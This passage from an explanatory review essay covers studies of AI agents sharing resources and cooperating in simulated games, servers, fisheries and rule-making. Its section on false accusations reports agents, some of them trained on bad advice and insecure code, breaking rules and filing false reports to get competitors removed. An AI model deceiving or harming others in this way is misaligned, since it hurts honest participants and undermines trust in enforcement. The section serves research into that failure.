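The comparison also favours the simplest population. Johnson gave its agents the right probability of going, such as two in seven when there were two places. The other agents were not given the number of places, although a separate program used it to turn their forecasts into probabilities. The agents in the two most sophisticated populations also started with habits spread evenly between following their forecast and doing the opposite. If they all make the same forecast, these habits cancel out, and on average half the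 agents go, however many places there are.

Seven agents flipping fair coins would produce the same pattern. The table gives the chance of an overload in each round:

| Places | Agents go with the right probability | Agents flip a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The coin-flippers do worse with up to three places and better with four or more, although they have no intelligence. With one place, Johnson's most sophisticated population overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds, close to the coin-flippers' 94 per cent. His main result may therefore show only that agents need to know how scarce a resource is. In a fairer comparison in the same paper, adding group formation to agents that already differ and learn reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points with two places.

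Johnson also reports that some agents did very well while the system failed, winning 84 per cent of the time when there was only one place. But since nobody could use the resource in an overloaded round, most of these wins came from staying away. He cites an experiment by Mori and colleagues in which larger commercial models did worse in the same game. That would be better evidence for his claim if the larger and smaller models had the same information.

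### Servers left idle

Using a resource well means filling its capacity as well as avoiding overloads. If seven agents each flip a coin to decide whether to use a resource with six places, they almost never overload it, but they leave an average of 2.5 places empty. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied this kind of waste in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Their 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline, using either of two servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as down.

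The agents first had to discover that A had recovered. In one test, the researchers scripted the opening rounds so that nobody had tried A since it failed. When the instructions didn't explain that A might recover, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never tried it in 1,152 decisions. When the agents had that explanation and a report that gave the time of each server's reading, Haiku tried A 99 per cent of the time and Luna 58 per cent.

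In another test, the agents had to share servers A and B. Nine jobs remained with one round to go, and every agent saw a record showing that A was working. A could finish six jobs and B two. All the Haiku agents chose A, so B stood idle and the group finished six jobs instead of eight. GPT-6.1 Sol did the same, even though it reasoned before answering. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose B and finished 4.9 jobs on average.

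The agents were told to finish their own jobs, but all choosing A was a poor way to do that. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of finishing there but would be certain to finish at B. Selfish agents who knew the numbers and calculated perfectly would each choose A with 81 per cent probability, and between them would finish 7.3 jobs on average. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents remained did not solve the problem.

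Hofstadter hoped that identical reasoners would cooperate because they would all reach the same conclusion. That helps when everyone should do the same thing, such as catch fewer fish, but does harm when they should do different things, as with the servers. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving each agent a different random number, without saying what it was for, raised the average from 6 jobs to 7.25 for Sol and from 5 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving the whole group the same number made Sol do worse than giving it no number. Haiku's agents still all chose A, but they spread out when the researchers gave them an explicit rule for using their numbers.

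### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Random numbers can't solve a social dilemma, because they don't make defection less profitable. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements that might solve one. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to earn as many points as it could for itself.

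The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor gains only if the partner shares the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price, and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus at the other's expense. With no special arrangement, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, whether or not it used reasoning.

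The researchers then added one of these arrangements:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's record. In one version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a program choose for them. A good mediator cooperates if everyone uses it, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who do.
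- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2, the defector earns 1 instead of 3 and the cooperator earns 2 instead of nothing. A selfish player should then cooperate whatever the other does. The agents had to propose their own contracts and mediators and vote on which to use.

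The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows the result after many generations in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not tested |
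| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection is also an equilibrium. Differences in cooperation between the arrangements therefore depend on how well the models used them. The models used reputation particularly badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

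GPT-4o, the oldest model and the most cooperative without any arrangement, gained the least from mediation and contracts. With mediation, it achieved 24 per cent of the possible gain, while Claude and both versions of Gemini achieved over 85 per cent. Greater ability thus seems to help selfish agents cooperate once they have a way to make cooperation benefit them, which fits the weakest version of the safeguard claim.

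The contracts divided the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning got 114 per cent of what it would have gained if everyone had cooperated instead of defecting, while Claude got only 56 per cent of its own potential gain. Contracts were also easier to use in the experiment than in real life, since drafting them cost nothing and nobody could refuse to pay.

### When users copy whatever earns most

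Selection for high earnings raised cooperation under these arrangements because defectors no longer earned the most. A game with an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round lasts five rounds on average. Over five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, two conditional cooperators, who cooperate until the other player defects, earn 10 points each. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 4 and the defector earns 7. Two defectors earn 5 each. If players meet at random, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors as long as they make up over a quarter of the population. Below that share, selection favours defection.

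In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that selection had the opposite effect in large groups. They asked three models to write strategies for selfish users and for users who cared about the group, and then to turn those strategies into computer programs. They then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more.

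| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff, scaled from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, selfish users took over and welfare was low in all three games.

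These games lasted 20 rounds, so repetition alone did not protect large groups. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round but not who, so withdrawing cooperation in a group of 64 punished everyone, rather than only the defector as in a pair. Group-minded users in small groups also had a better chance of meeting only each other. If half the population is group-minded, one in 16 groups of four will contain only group-minded users, but practically no group of 64 will.

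The temptation to defect was also greater in the large groups. In the public goods game, contributing 1 point returned half a point to the contributor in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Tewolde and colleagues tested groups of at most three, and Willis and colleagues did not test mediators or contracts. It is still unknown whether mediators or contracts would sustain cooperation in a group of 64.

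### Laws for a shrinking lake

Agents may be able to write their own rules as well as follow rules from researchers. In Rehm's version of the GovSim fishery, five agents propose laws as short computer programs, preview each law's effects, and vote. Each agent needs 7 units of fish a month.

When the lake could hold 100 units, the share of runs that lasted a year without starvation was higher when laws were allowed (75 per cent, up from 52.5), although the difference could be due to chance. In another version the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 units a month, enough for four agents. Almost every group then failed, with or without laws.

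The agents had thought of expelling members as a remedy. Across all the ordinary runs with laws, about 17 per cent of their proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, but less than 2 per cent of these passed. In a controlled test with a single law, agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the difference.

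Adding one sentence could matter even more. When the lake could not feed everyone, 91 per cent of agents voted for their own removal after reading a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5 per cent after reading one about self-interest.

Reluctance to expel others may be reasonable, but the agents often failed even when they had an alternative. Some groups started with 100 units in a common treasury. The lake was short by at most 7 units a month, or 84 over the year, so the treasury could have covered the shortage. The agents had to pass a law to share it out, and only 11 of 40 groups got through the year without starvation.

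### False accusations

Agents can also misuse the system that enforces their rules. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in three simulations: a fishery, a market for chatbot services, and advertising on social media. In the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game. Half the agents had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the simulations, and these agents broke the rules more often than the others.

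In the two commercial simulations, these agents also made false reports against competitors, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as it removed rule-breakers. In the fishery their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an agent that overfishes leaves more fish for the rest. However, agents instructed to win by any means made many false reports there too.

Ye and Steinhardt then designed systems that track how reliable each agent's reports have been and penalise repeated false reports more heavily. The best system wrongly removed about half as many honest agents as the simplest one while catching the same share of rule-breakers. Valencia's farmers guarded against a similar abuse by barring officials from judging cases on their own canal.

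### From simulated agents to deployed ones

AI agents already compete for shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues mention that programs collecting training data for AI models have knocked small code-hosting websites offline by sending too many requests at once. Like the agents in the energy simulation, these programs have no obvious way to agree on a limit. But the case doesn't show how often such failures happen, or whether more capable agents would cause fewer of them.

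Some of the simulations are closer to real tasks than others. Software agents may choose servers for jobs in practice, so the idle capacity in that simulation is a fairly direct warning. A real shared battery's charge would not grow like a fish stock, and there would be limits on how fast anyone could draw from it, so an agent that drained the simulated reserve might be unable to drain a real one.

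Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, and the same model can behave differently from one day to the next. Without the record that server A was working, GPT-6 Luna chose that server between 27 and 52 per cent of the time in different rounds of testing with the same instructions. Anyone who wants to let agents share a real resource would need to test the exact models, instructions and rules they plan to use, and retest whenever any of these change.
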